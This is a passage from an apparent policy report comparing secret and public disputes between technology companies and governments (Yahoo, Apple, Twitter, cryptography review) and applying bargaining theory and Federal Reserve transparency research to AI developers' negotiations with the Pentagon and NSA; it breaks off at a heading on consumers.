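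In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency would tell them which passages it wanted changed and, as far as it could, why. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a five-member advisory committee, but could still publish regardless of the committee's advice. The NSA's director would choose two of the members and the president's science adviser the other three. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the arrangement.

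Davida was the only member to dissent. In a minority report, *The Case Against Restraints on Non-Governmental Research in Cryptography*, he argued that private businesses and citizens increasingly needed good encryption, and that review would discourage the people who could provide it. He also thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of other researchers instead of holding them back. His objection to a voluntary system was reasonable, because a young academic might hesitate to ignore a request from an intelligence agency even if the law allowed it, and a company that sells to the government has more reason to hesitate.

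The comparison favors the government in one important respect, because careless publication of the 2026 findings could harm the public directly. The developers had found ways to attack methods that people rely on every day. Davida and Nicolai had invented ways to protect messages, and publishing their designs might have made the NSA's eavesdropping harder but would not have exposed anyone who was already using encryption. The success of publicity in 1978 is therefore a poor argument for releasing the 2026 findings in full.

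The earlier cases are a better argument for disclosing the request. Davida and Nicolai each received a written order under a named statute, which let them appeal to the secretary of commerce and seek compensation. Newspapers could explain what the government had done without printing the designs. The 1981 review applied only to papers about to be published and let researchers continue their work, whereas the NSA's reported request in 2026 covered the research itself. The study group also published its terms, along with Davida's objections, so researchers could decide whether to cooperate. In 2026, cryptographers outside the companies learned about the pause from newspapers, and as of December 7 the NSA had shown its proposed rules to the developers but had not published them.

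## Earlier technology disputes handled under secrecy

Courts, an inspector general and the companies involved have released much of the record of four older disputes between technology companies and governments, so outsiders can read far more about them than about the NSA's request to pause. Each dispute concerns how a government gets customers' data or what a company may tell the public about that access. Readers can use the records to check who could challenge the government's claims while the evidence was secret, and what changed once the dispute became public.

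### What gag orders forbid

In three of the four disputes, the law stopped the company from talking about the government's demands. American law restricts what companies can say about orders they receive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and about national security letters, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). The government can use FISA orders to obtain the content of messages, but it can use the letters to obtain only records about them. A company that receives a FISA order generally has to keep the surveillance secret, but like a company that receives a letter, it can ask a court to review the ban.

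Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company may receive a technical capability notice, which orders it to keep its systems ready for surveillance warrants. The company is automatically barred from revealing the notice or its contents without the home secretary's permission, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. The home secretary can therefore choose whom the company talks to about the notice.

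These bans bind the company, but a government can still describe its own demand in public whenever it chooses, and the company can't answer.

### Yahoo in the surveillance court

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order internet companies, without individual warrants, to help monitor people reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused to obey the orders it received, known as directives. That November the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to compel it. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The customers could not argue this themselves because they did not know about the directives.

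The court ruled against Yahoo on April 25, 2008. On May 9, the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt, and the court refused to let the company delay compliance until its appeal was decided, according to the intelligence director's office and the Justice Department (*Statement by the ODNI and the U.S. DOJ on the Declassification*, 2014). ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. If Yahoo had held out for the 15 more weeks the appeals court took to rule, it would have owed about $57 billion. The threat led Yahoo to begin complying in May, well before it lost the appeal on August 22.

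Yahoo could contest the law but only some of the facts, because the government gave the judges briefs and a classified appendix that Yahoo's lawyer did not see, even though he had a security clearance. Yahoo asked for a copy of the appendix with everything above his clearance removed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2014), written in 2008 and released six years later, explains that the statute did not require the government to provide one and the court did not order it to. The court did criticize the government, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Shell Game the Government Played During Protect America Act Challenge* (2016), for "changes and missteps" that had greatly delayed the case and forced the judge to order extra briefing. Only the judge and the two parties knew about those missteps.

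In January 2009 the appeals court published a redacted opinion that did not name Yahoo. Other companies could read the legal holding, but they couldn't tell which company had fought the government, so they couldn't ask it how. According to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, which cites The Washington Post, the government, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data. Yahoo's competitors thus learned of its defeat from the government. An AI developer negotiating alone with an agency could similarly hear about a rival's concession only when the agency finds it useful to share.

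The secret lasted until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. News reports named Yahoo as a participant, and customers sued. Yahoo's *Reply in Support* (2013) cited the lawsuits and public pressure as reasons to unseal the record. According to ZwillGen's *FISA Court of Review Issues Unsealing Order* (2013), Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, could not acknowledge that he had argued the case until the court lifted the seal that summer. Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014 and more in 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

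Publicity helped Yahoo's reputation but did not change the ruling. In July 2008, while the appeal was still pending, Congress had already replaced the Protect America Act with a law with more safeguards, such as requiring a judge's approval before the government targets an American abroad. Neither the final ruling nor the later publicity, then, led to those safeguards. The release did strengthen the case for letting outside lawyers argue against the government in the surveillance court, a change Congress approved in 2015.

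### Apple and the FBI

In 2016 the US government took a dispute with Apple to open court, although Apple had reportedly asked it to file any application under seal. After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. Prosecutors filed publicly on February 16, 2016, and before Apple had a chance to respond, they obtained an order requiring it to help the FBI get into the phone. Apple then asked the court to cancel the order.

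The application, which Sanchez quotes, stated that the help "can only be provided by Apple." On March 21 prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked, and they dropped the case. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

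The Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates the department's own staff, later examined whether the FBI had needed Apple's help. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2018) found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when its director, James Comey, testified to Congress or when prosecutors first went to court, so their statements were not inaccurate at the time. But the FBI had not exhausted its other options.

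The unit responsible for the phone searched informally and did not document whom it had asked. It asked other units and agencies only about techniques they already had, and did not ask them to check with their outside vendors. It also described the matter as a criminal case, which may have led people to leave out classified techniques. A second unit, which had such techniques, began calling its own vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before the court filing. Its chief knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. By his account, the vendor prioritized the work at his request, and it demonstrated the method on March 20. The FBI disputed this, saying the vendor had finished on its own and come forward, but the inspector general noted that testimony from three FBI managers contradicted the FBI's version.

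The first unit's chief was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue, and asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Amy Hess, the executive in charge of the FBI's technology work, called the phone the "poster child" for the bureau's campaign against encryption it could not break. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2018), a digital rights group, took the inspector general's report as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more about setting a precedent than about this phone. The evidence supports that suspicion about the unit chief, who the inspector general thought may not have wanted to research every solution. It supports it less well for the FBI's leaders, because Hess pressed her staff for a straight answer and later reported her own suspicions.

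Because the case was public, Apple could argue the law openly, and outside groups could read the filings and submit their own arguments. But this did not expose the weak point in the government's case. Apple could not have known about the vendor, and the judge, the prosecutors and Comey did not know either. In Pozen's terms, this was a deep secret even inside the FBI. It came out after two years, because Hess feared that she and Comey had misled Congress and because an inspector could question cleared staff and read their notes.

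The court never decided whether the government can make a company break its own security, so the next phone maker to receive such an order would have had to argue the question from the beginning.

### Twitter and the reporting bands

Twitter wanted to publish how many national security letters and FISA orders it had received. Before 2014 the government treated all such totals as classified, including a total of zero. It relaxed the rule after Snowden's leak and requests from the industry, and Congress wrote a broader version into law in 2015. A company may now choose among four ways of reporting:

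| What the company counts | How often | Width of each band |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, with some further detail on the last group | Twice a year | 1,000 |
| Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders | Twice a year | 500 |
| All demands together | Twice a year | 250 |
| All demands together | Once a year | 100 |

The lowest reporting band always includes zero. In an example from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, a company that chose the second reporting option after receiving one FISA order for content, three other FISA orders and no national security letters would report "0 to 499" for each of the three categories. It could not tell its customers that it had received no letters.

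In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft covering the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact totals of demands, along with narrower bands such as 1–24. Because these bands started at one, they would have revealed whether Twitter had received any demands. The FBI replied in September that the information was classified, and Twitter sued.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, and accepted that Twitter wanted to speak on a matter of public concern. But classified evidence persuaded the judges that foreign adversaries could learn from exact figures which services the government was watching and which were safer to use. Twitter's outside lawyers received only unclassified versions of the government's statements, and the court held that this satisfied due process.

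One of the three judges, Lawrence VanDyke, agreed with the result but thought the unclassified evidence was enough to support it. His approach is fairer to the company, which could at least answer the evidence he relied on, whereas the majority's approach leaves a company arguing against reasons it has not seen. EFF called the decision a "new low in judicial deference" to claims of national security. The court's concern about letting a company report zero demands was reasonable, since a spy would like to know that a service has never received one. That concern seems weaker for a large service that any careful spy already assumes the government can reach. Twitter's figures were also more than nine years old by the time of the ruling.

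Only the number of national security requests Twitter received was secret. The public knew the numbers were being withheld, and Twitter could discuss its lawsuit freely, but it still did not win the right to publish any of the figures it sought. All companies can now report such requests in numerical ranges because of Snowden's leak, companies' joint appeals, and action by Congress. The first version of those ranges was already in force when Twitter submitted its draft transparency report to the government.

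### Apple and the British notice

Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service, keeps the encryption keys on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if it receives a warrant. On February 7, 2025, The Washington Post reported that the British home secretary had secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice in January, demanding access to encrypted accounts worldwide. Apple declined to comment. Later that month it withdrew the setting in Britain, which let customers see one consequence of the notice without Apple breaking the ban on discussing it. People there who had not already turned the setting on still cannot use it.

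Senior officials, as well as the public, learned of the British demand from the leak. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that she had not known about the issue before the press reports. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about "with China."

Apple took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked for a secret hearing that would not appear on the tribunal's public list. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges called that "a truly extraordinary step" and explained why they had refused. They listed the hearing without naming the parties. News organizations, campaigners and five members of the US Congress then wrote to object to the secrecy, and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty filed their own complaint the day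 before the hearing. Yahoo's customers could not object in 2007 because nobody had told them about the dispute. On April 7 the tribunal ruled that the parties' names and the subject of the case could be public.

In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported a new order. According to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), it covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026. Keenan and Basri infer that the Home Office replaced or substantially changed the notice under American pressure. If so, the leak helped Apple's foreign customers more than the first lawsuit did, because without it Gabbard would not have known about the demand and could not have objected.

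Throughout this period the Home Office refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. The tribunal heard arguments about that refusal in September 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). Everyone could attend the first part of the hearing, but the campaign groups had to leave for the second and Apple had to leave for the third. Whenever a party was out of the room, a lawyer instructed by the tribunal argued in support of that party's interests, an arrangement Yahoo and Twitter did not have.

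British judges usually accept a minister's assessment of a security risk unless it is irrational. On November 19 the tribunal rejected this one and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The Home Office had said its investigations found no government source for the newspaper stories, but it gave no details. Stanciuc's *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026) reports that the judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized the briefings. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the Home Office had produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 did any harm, although it had predicted harm from those too.

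The British government had also let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general. Two American legislators told the tribunal that the same permission expressly barred Apple from giving Congress further details. If they are right, the Home Office let Apple brief the officials whose cooperation Britain needed but limited what it could tell legislators who might have held a hearing.

For almost two years, British officials said they could not admit that the secret encryption notice to Apple existed. On the day of the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

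The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal will decide later how much of them to release. It has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The judges can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The Home Office can still avoid further disclosure by withdrawing the notice or settling the case.

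### Limits of the comparison

These disputes concern customers' data, and a company has different options in a dispute over the military use of a model. The governments could not get what they wanted from Yahoo or Apple by changing suppliers, so they used legal compulsion, and each company could contest the meaning of the statute in court. The Pentagon, by contrast, can buy from another developer, and its main means of pressure on Anthropic was exclusion. The NSA's request to pause research apparently came without a legal order that a developer could appeal.

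Yahoo and Apple also had a commercial reason to defend their customers, who care about the privacy of their email and phones. When a military uses an AI model, the people most affected may be soldiers, or civilians in another country. They aren't the developer's customers, and they would find it hard to sue even if they knew how the military was using the model. The developer may still defend their interests, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons, but it does so on principle or for the sake of its other customers.

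The earlier reasons for secrecy also apply only partly to AI disputes. Publishing an exact count of surveillance orders might prompt a target to change services. A contract clause on autonomous weapons reveals much less about any particular operation, so the reasoning in Twitter's case does little to justify keeping such a clause secret. That reasoning better justifies secrecy about a method of breaking encryption, which could do far more damage than anything in Twitter's two-page report.

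Apple could protest by withdrawing a feature, and the public noticed. A developer whose model already runs on a classified system does not have that option, because it cannot switch the model off and the public would not notice if it did.

All four disputes are on record because someone resisted, and in most of them someone else leaked information. A company that agreed in 2007 and whose agreement stayed secret would not appear here. The four cases therefore probably overstate how often companies fight such demands and how often the public finds out.

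## How an audience changes bargaining

A developer and an agency negotiating a contract have to agree with each other, whereas Yahoo, Apple and Twitter could each ask a judge to decide who was right. An audience affects what each side can safely offer. Political scientists and economists have studied this effect mainly in diplomacy, legislatures and central banks, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a company bargaining with an agency.

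### Concessions behind closed doors

Negotiators often need to suggest things they have not decided to do. A developer might ask an agency privately whether it would accept a strict rule on surveillance if the developer dropped its limits on cyber operations. If the agency says no, the developer can return to its old position. If it had asked in public, employees who object to cyber operations would have learned that their company was willing to give way, and the company would have gained nothing in exchange. Publicity most harms trades across several issues, because each onlooker may care about only one of them.

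*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) models representatives who bargain for people unsure whether their representative shares their aims. If those people can watch, a representative can show loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve the people better. Talks therefore fail more often in public. The result depends on the doubt about loyalty, since a negotiator whose own side trusts her has less need to demonstrate it.

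In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people represented doubt their negotiator's skill at judging what the other side will accept. Less skilled negotiators try to look skilled by bargaining more aggressively when these people can watch the talks than they would in private. An AI developer's employees could easily doubt both how firmly their chief executive holds the company's principles and how well he understands the officials he deals with. An official's superiors may have similar doubts about him. Michael was negotiating on behalf of a secretary who had already ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" provision.

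An audience can also strengthen a negotiator. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* considers an audience that can end the talks if it sees the other side reject an offer. The other side then rejects fewer offers, because a refusal might end the negotiation, and the negotiator can ask for more. A developer's employees could help it in this way only if officials believed the employees could stop a deal. Google's employees had only partial success in opposing Project Maven.

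The rank of the negotiators matters too. Eric Min, a political scientist who studies declassified diplomatic documents, argued that direct talks between President Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un might be unwise. He thought talks that start between leaders are less likely to stay private, so the participants are more likely to posture. A company can disown an idea a junior negotiator floated, but Anthropic's chief executive was exchanging drafts himself by December 2025.

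### Public commitments

Publicity can help a negotiator by making it harder to back down. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1960s. His example was the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve to avoid a crash.

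A public statement is a weaker commitment than one that makes retreat impossible. The negotiator can still back down, but would lose standing with onlookers, a loss known as an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) includes this cost in a model of an international crisis. At each moment, two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

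In Fearon's crisis, the growing penalty for backing down reveals how determined a leader is, because a leader who expected to give in would avoid raising it. The penalty can also change what a leader wants, since someone who would not have fought over the original issue may come to prefer fighting to humiliation. If only one leader reaches that point, the other can give way. If both reach it before either has learned how determined the other is, they go to war.

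For an AI developer and an agency, the equivalent of war is the end of their business together, plus any penalty the agency adds. A public refusal, such as Amodei's on February 26, commits a developer only if onlookers can tell whether it has retreated and can hurt it for doing so. A secret contract makes a retreat hard to detect, so the developer could publicly promise to hold firm, concede in the contract and announce a success. An agency that knows this has less reason to believe the promise. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore insist that the agency let it publish the relevant clause.

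### A worked example

Suppose a developer and an agency can divide 100 points of value by signing a contract. If they fail to agree, the developer gets 30 points from other customers and the agency gets 40 by using another supplier. Without a deal they get 70 points in total, so a deal adds 30. The developer will accept 30 points or more, and the agency will give it up to 60.

| | Least the developer will accept | Most the agency will let it have | Shares that satisfy both |
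|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has spoken publicly | 30 | 60 | 30 to 60 |
| The developer vows to take no less than 55 | 55 | 60 | 55 to 60 |
| The agency also vows to concede no more than 50 | 55 | 50 | None |

The developer's vow works because breaking it would carry an audience cost of 30. If the developer accepted a share of 50, it would be left with 20, which is less than the 30 it can get without a deal. The agency therefore has to offer at least 55 or find another supplier. If the audience cost were only 10, a share of 50 would still leave the developer with 40, and the agency could ignore the vow and wait. The audience cost has to be at least 25 to rule out every share below 55.

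Next, the agency vows publicly to concede no more than 50, and would lose 20 points by retreating. If it then gave the developer 55, it would keep 45 and lose 20 of that, leaving 25, which is less than the 40 it would get from another supplier. Each side would now rather walk away than break its word, so the developer gets 30, the agency gets 40, and they lose the 30 points that a deal would have added.

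An agency that understood the developer's position would not make that vow, because conceding 55 would leave it with 45, which is better than 40. The vow makes sense if the agency underestimates the developer's audience cost. If it thought that cost was only 10, it would expect the developer to settle for 50 or less. The two sides might also speak before either has heard the other. Or the agency might accept the loss of this contract to show other developers that it won't give in.

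The agency and the developer can still reach a deal if they reduce the audience costs of backing down. The agency could concede 55 if its audience cost fell from 20 to 5, and the developer could accept 50 if its cost fell from 30 to 20. Vague wording that lets both claim success might reduce these costs, as might a private meeting in which they agree to announce the result together.

### When the issue cannot be divided

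Points can be divided in any proportion, but a contract either contains a particular ban or does not. Suppose only two contracts are possible. One includes a ban on autonomous weapons and is worth 57 points to the developer and 43 to the agency. The other omits the ban and is worth 35 to the developer and 65 to the agency. In private, both sides prefer either contract to no agreement and argue only about which one to sign.

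If the developer vows never to drop the ban, with the same audience cost of 30, the contract without the ban becomes worthless to it. The agency then signs the contract with the ban, because 43 is still better than 40. If the agency vows first, with its audience cost of 20, it gets the contract it wants. Each side therefore has a strong reason to vow early, since a single believable vow settles the dispute. If both sides vow, a mediator has no middle position to suggest.

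Some indivisible disputes would go unresolved in private as well. If the contract without the ban gave the developer 25 and the agency 75, the developer would refuse it. If the contract with the ban gave the developer 65 and the agency 35, the agency would refuse it. They could still agree to drop the ban if the agency added something worth between 5 and 35 to the developer, such as a higher price or help with protecting its models from theft. But a developer that has called the ban a matter of principle will find such an offer hard to accept in front of its employees.

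Limits on use can leave more room for compromise than their wording suggests. Amodei and Michael found room to negotiate over exceptions, bulk data and a few words about the law, even though "no mass surveillance" sounds like a yes-or-no demand. Few onlookers will follow a debate at that level of detail. When one side makes a public vow, a clause that could be written in many ways tends to become a ban that is either kept or dropped, which makes the dispute harder to settle than it was in private.

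### Offers written for onlookers

So far both sides have wanted a deal. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, showed why a negotiator might want its offer refused. In their model, Congress sends the president a bill he must sign or veto. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, but voters do not know the president's and try to infer them from the bill and his response. The president wants to look moderate, and Congress wants him to look extreme. So Congress sometimes writes a bill it knows he will veto, even though a compromise would have left both better off than existing law.

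The model implies that a president's approval should fall after a veto. Using data from 1956 to 1992, Groseclose and McCarty found that approval dropped by about two percentage points after the veto of a major bill, roughly twice the effect of a one-point fall in GDP. This supports the idea that voters draw conclusions from vetoes, but it does not show how often Congress wrote bills to provoke vetoes.

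An agency could use the same tactic by offering terms that make a developer's refusal look unreasonable. The "all lawful uses" clause would work, because a company that rejects it has to explain why it objects to something legal. But the evidence that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to refuse is weak, since Michael was still trying to reach a deal after Hegseth had announced the company's exclusion. The comparison is also imperfect because the voters in the model all think less of an extreme president, whereas some people watching a developer may admire its refusal.

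Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, argues that a private threat can work, even though audience costs seem to require a public one, because the target also has an audience. A leader who gives in to a public threat looks weak at home, but one who gives in to a private threat may escape notice. A private threat is less believable because whoever makes it can drop it more easily, but the target can also comply more easily. In his model, these effects can balance, so that a private threat compels the target as well as a fully believable public one does.

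The NSA's reported requests fit Kurizaki's argument, because three developers apparently paused research without any public demand. But the developers may have agreed with the agency's reasons, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. Once reporters learned of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic could no longer comply without its employees, customers and rivals knowing. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to sign, the leak of the deadline made that harder.

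When several parties compete, private talks can favor whoever has something to give out. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could communicate publicly or privately. Participants who had to compete used private messages to seek favors from those in power and made backroom deals. They competed less and shared more equally when all communication had to be public.

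Publicity would likewise make it harder for the Pentagon to use one developer's concession to pressure the next, at least if every developer's agreed terms were public. The experiment is only suggestive, because laboratory participants have no classified information to protect and no future contracts to lose.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Some of the best evidence on how an audience changes real discussions comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

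Greenspan had warned Congress that Federal Reserve policymakers would stop voicing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" if the public could soon read them. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." Because most of the policymakers learned of the transcripts unexpectedly, researchers can compare what they said when they thought no outsider would read it with what they said afterward.

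In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) examined what members said as well as how they voted at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, because members who object in discussion often go along with the final vote. After the change, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Their 2004 working paper found this effect for both current interest rates and the committee's stated leaning about future ones.

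In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to measure what 19 members said in the four years before and after the change. They also compared newcomers with veterans, on the theory that people with less established reputations have more to gain or lose from outside readers. The table gives their results for the part of the meeting in which members debate what to do about interest rates. Each figure is a percentage of the average before the change.

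| | Average change per member | Further difference between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +29.9% | +17.3% (not statistically significant) |
| Separate statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |

Members gave longer, more prepared speeches and questioned each other less. These averages may partly reflect other changes, because staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions, and the economy was changing too. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is more reliable because it cancels out anything that affected everyone at a given meeting alike. When the researchers repeated this comparison with a false starting date in October 1990, they found almost no such differences.

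Newcomers also became less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But in the earlier part of each meeting, when members describe the state of the economy, newcomers used more data and raised a wider range of topics than before. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, then took up more of those topics. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of candor.

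Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement after the change. Governors had previously disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time, and that rate fell by about ten percentage points. Even so, they estimate that openness made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings to appear competent and unbiased. By their estimate, recommendations improved in recessions but worsened in booms.

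The estimate depends on a model that classifies every moment as a boom or a recession and every recommendation as favoring higher or lower rates. Still, the estimate weakens the inference that less disagreement means worse decisions. The study also found that regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts once they expected people to read their remarks. The model implies that openness leads to more mistakes when conditions differ more between regions, which suggests that negotiating in public may be riskier when the negotiators' audiences want different things.

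These studies are better evidence about candor than about bargaining. Committee members work for the same institution on a shared problem, and none of them can choose to deal with someone else instead. A developer and an agency deliberately withhold information from each other, and each may prefer no deal. The closest comparison to a committee is joint testing, in which CAISI's staff and a developer's engineers both want to learn what a model can do. If they expected outsiders to read their discussions, they would probably prepare more carefully and ask fewer questions. When a model is new and nobody knows what to look for, asking fewer questions could lead them to miss something important.

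The evidence may also apply to the written record of a negotiation. Committee members changed their behavior even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. The emails between Amodei and Michael came out less than four months after the last known draft. Anyone who negotiates with the Pentagon now has reason to write with a judge or a reporter in mind and to save candid suggestions for phone calls. Greenspan similarly used to visit governors in their offices before meetings to explain his views. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked outside Washington and had fewer chances for such conversations.

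### Do onlookers punish a retreat?

The argument about commitment depends on whether onlookers punish inconsistency. Historical cases are a poor test, because leaders who expect punishment avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the punishment rarely occurs. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by including experiments in opinion surveys.

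Tomz asked more than a thousand American adults about an invented crisis in which one country invaded another. Respondents read, at random, either that the president had stayed out from the beginning or that he had threatened to use force and then backed down. The invader succeeded in both versions, so any difference in respondents' opinions came from the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat. This gap grew with the level of escalation and appeared under a wide range of conditions.

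This shows that people disapprove of an empty threat, but not whether their disapproval is strong enough to change a leader's decision. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the political cost of going to war. In the worked example, audience costs of 10 and 30 lead to different results, and a developer can't learn which one it faces from a survey about an imaginary president.

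A developer that says its model will not serve a certain purpose is promising to stay out of something, whereas Tomz tested a threat to intervene. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* describes an experiment that tested both. A president who promised to stay out and then intervened lost support, but less than one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. If customers and employees react the same way, a developer that abandons a stated limit will lose some support, but less than Tomz's result would suggest.

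Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat. The public cares more about the policy than about whether leaders keep their word. It also cares about the country's honor whether or not leaders have made a threat. The authoritarian governments that receive such threats do not interpret them as the theory predicts. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

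The objection about vagueness applies less to the Pentagon dispute than to most diplomacy. Amodei named two specific uses, and Hegseth set a specific deadline and penalty, so neither could easily claim later that he had meant something else. Hegseth did leave himself some room by making two alternative threats. He carried out one, which let him drop the other without visible embarrassment. The objection about how the other side perceives a commitment applies better, because Michael took Anthropic's public position as hostility rather than as a sign that the company could no longer give way.

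The objection about policy has the most serious consequences for a developer. Employees who oppose autonomous weapons will be angry if their company agrees to build them, whatever its chief executive said beforehand. The person who told Reuters that Amodei could not give in without alienating his supporters may have been describing their views on weapons and surveillance more than their dislike of broken promises. If so, a public vow adds little to the pressure on the developer, which depends mainly on whether those supporters will find out what it signed. A company that had said nothing publicly would face much of the same backlash once the contract came out, while one that expected the contract to stay secret could concede with little fear of it.

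## What public controversy does to each side's incentives

Employees, consumers, business customers and competitors all watch a public dispute. Some may reward a developer for refusing the government, while others may be frightened away. Voters, legislators and other companies that sell to the government also watch how officials act.

### Employees

Google's part in Project Maven is the best-known case of employees changing a developer's decision. Company emails and internal documents show that Google tried to keep its role in the drone program quiet, according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. Employees asked Google to pull out in a letter of April 2018, which made a business argument as well as a moral one, warning that the work could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent." About 4,000 people had signed by the end of the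 month, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Far fewer resigned. Kelleher (2018) puts the number in the dozens, while *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) mentions only several.

In early June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*. On June 7, Google promised not to pursue many kinds of weapons and surveillance technology.

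Google removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and two of its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use Google's technology on its classified systems.

Employees had objected again in the meantime, and more than 600 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. That same week, a day after Anthropic sued, Google announced that it would supply the Pentagon with software for building AI agents for unclassified work, The Information (2026) reported.

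Employees may have had less power in 2026 because they had fewer other employers to move to. An engineer who objected to Maven could move to a company that did no military work, but by July 2025 all four of the largest American developers had Pentagon contracts. The employees were also asking for less. In 2018 they wanted Google to cancel a particular contract, whereas in 2026 they were defending a competitor's limits. Governments can also use contracts to protect themselves from employee pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes one that forbids suppliers from halting service because of a boycott. Under such a clause, employees can still embarrass their managers, but the managers can't end the work without breaching the contract.

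### Consumers

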